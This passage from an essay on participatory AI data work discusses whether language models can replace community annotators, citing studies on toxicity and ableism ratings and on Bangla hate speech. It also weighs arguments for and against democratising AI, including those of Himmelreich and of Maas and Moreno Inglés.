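Organisers may therefore keep control of a dataset because nobody else wants the job. People who give a project a few evenings can reasonably decline to study licences. They may still object if a company uses the data in a way they did not expect. A project could allow for this by giving a few contributors a continuing role, as AImpower.org does with its data stewards.

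Chandhiramowuli and colleagues ask whether data work can be reparative, that is, help make amends to people whom technology companies have neglected. They argue that a better dataset may reduce future harm but makes no amends by itself, because contributors still cannot hold the companies to account. Tattle could not remove this limit by changing its own projects, because the platforms had never agreed to anything. Microsoft's image libraries have a similar weakness, since no developer has to use them.

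### If a model can supply the labels

A project that invites people only because their labels improve its model no longer has a reason to invite them once something else can supply acceptable labels more cheaply. Language models are increasingly able to supply such labels.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict what a group thinks. The test used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question, who said whether they personally found the comment toxic. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. The models were more accurate than individual people, including members of the group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings.

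This is a real advantage for a project that can afford only a few labels, but an average of three to five labels is a rough guide. Suppose that a share *p* of a group finds a comment toxic, and a project asks *k* randomly chosen members for a yes or no. The average of their answers has this expected squared error:

expected squared error = p × (1 − p) / k

If 60% of the group finds the comment toxic and the project asks four people, the variance of the estimate is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06, which corresponds to a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model with the same typical error does just as well as those four people. With 50 people, the typical error falls to about 7 points, so a model has to be much more accurate to replace a good survey than to replace a handful of annotators.

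The models also estimated a group's average, which doesn't show who disagreed or why. Amin and colleagues say people remain essential for very specific or under-represented groups, and wherever taking part matters in itself. Many participatory projects involve such groups.

One experiment found much larger gaps between disabled people's ratings and those of toxicity classifiers. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments, of which 175 were ableist, meaning that they demeaned or patronised disabled people. They had 130 disabled people rate the toxicity of the comments on a ten-point scale. The ableist comments received an average rating of 7.07 from disabled people and 2.46 from three widely used classifiers.

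Three of the four language models in the study also rated toxicity significantly lower than disabled people did. But three of the four rated ableism higher than disabled people did, especially in comments that were not ableist. Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations and often found them generic, clinical or judgemental.

These results are weaker evidence about current models because the language models tested date from 2024. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, since Phutane and colleagues gave the human raters definitions of toxicity and ableism but deliberately left them out of the models' instructions. They also asked the models for their own ratings, whereas Amin and colleagues asked models to predict what a group would say. A model may do much better at the second task.

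How well models label data may also depend on the language. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label hate speech in Bangla without first giving them labelled examples. They found bias and substantial instability in the models' judgements. Larger models were not reliably better, and smaller models more closely suited to the task were often more consistent.

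Such failures are an unreliable basis for the case for participation, because models keep improving. Some instrumental reasons for participation would remain even if models became excellent annotators. A team needs people's answers to find out whether a model predicts them well, and it needs new answers as language changes, as Tattle found with slurs. A model also cannot film a blind person's own keys. But checking a model takes far fewer people than labelling a whole dataset, and the team chooses what those people check.

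The intrinsic reason for participation does not depend on how accurate a model is. Even a model that perfectly predicted how people with dwarfism would rate a picture could not consent to the use of their photographs or refuse a company access to those photographs, and its predictions would not help members who want to change the rules. A better model can completely replace participants who have only ever supplied labels, but the project still has to ask participants if they have a right to decide something.

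### Whether participation is worth its cost

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the demand has weak foundations, and that meeting it would duplicate existing institutions and use so many resources that it would create new injustices. The paper also argues that popular participation has moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. Himmelreich would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions.

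*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the argument about cost in more detail before answering it. Participation takes money and time, and may lead to worse-informed decisions. It can still be justified where an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or binds them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich holds that AI does none of these things by itself. A court, for example, coerces people whether or not it uses software, so the demand for a democratic say applies to the court rather than to its software.

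Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work, and that this is also coercion. This uses the word "coercion" too broadly, since people cannot easily opt out of spreadsheets either, and few would want a public vote on how to design them.

A narrower version of the argument seems stronger. If a child welfare agency uses a model to score families, the categories in the training data help determine which families the agency investigates. Democratic control of the agency is incomplete unless it extends to those categories. This gives people grounds to demand a say in that system, but not in every app that recognises objects.

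The more important part of the reply distinguishes participation from empowerment. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that more participation is not necessarily better, and they want to involve representative groups rather than everybody. They object that developers usually decide whom to invite and which suggestions to accept, so participants depend on the developers' goodwill and gain no power, however often they take part. They compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat subjects well but gives them no guarantee that this will continue.

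This distinction weakens Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation, because making decisions does not have to take more time or effort than supplying labour. The board of Little People of America can refuse a developer's request for pictures in a single meeting. The objection applies most strongly to participation that takes many hours and decides nothing, which advocates of empowerment have little reason to defend.

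The objection still has some force. Somebody had to organise each community before it could refuse anything, and groups that already have staff and money will find this easiest. A veto also leaves people who wanted the system worse off. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as plausible but mistaken. It also acknowledges that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, which makes it hard to say what would be given up to achieve it.

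Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth". They would require an independent person or body trained in involving stakeholders to join the design process. Developers would have to disclose participants' input and their own response to it, and participants could contest the result. The EU's AI Act is much weaker, since its recitals mention involving stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate".

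The independent person would resemble a participation broker whose job does not depend on the developer. This is fairly close to Himmelreich's own preference for better public institutions, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. But participants still could not choose the goal unless the law also let them refuse a system altogether, an option that Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would require.

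They also suggest exploring other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives that own digital platforms. Ownership would let a group choose the goal from the start, but the group would then have to find the money for everything else, as Te Hiku did.
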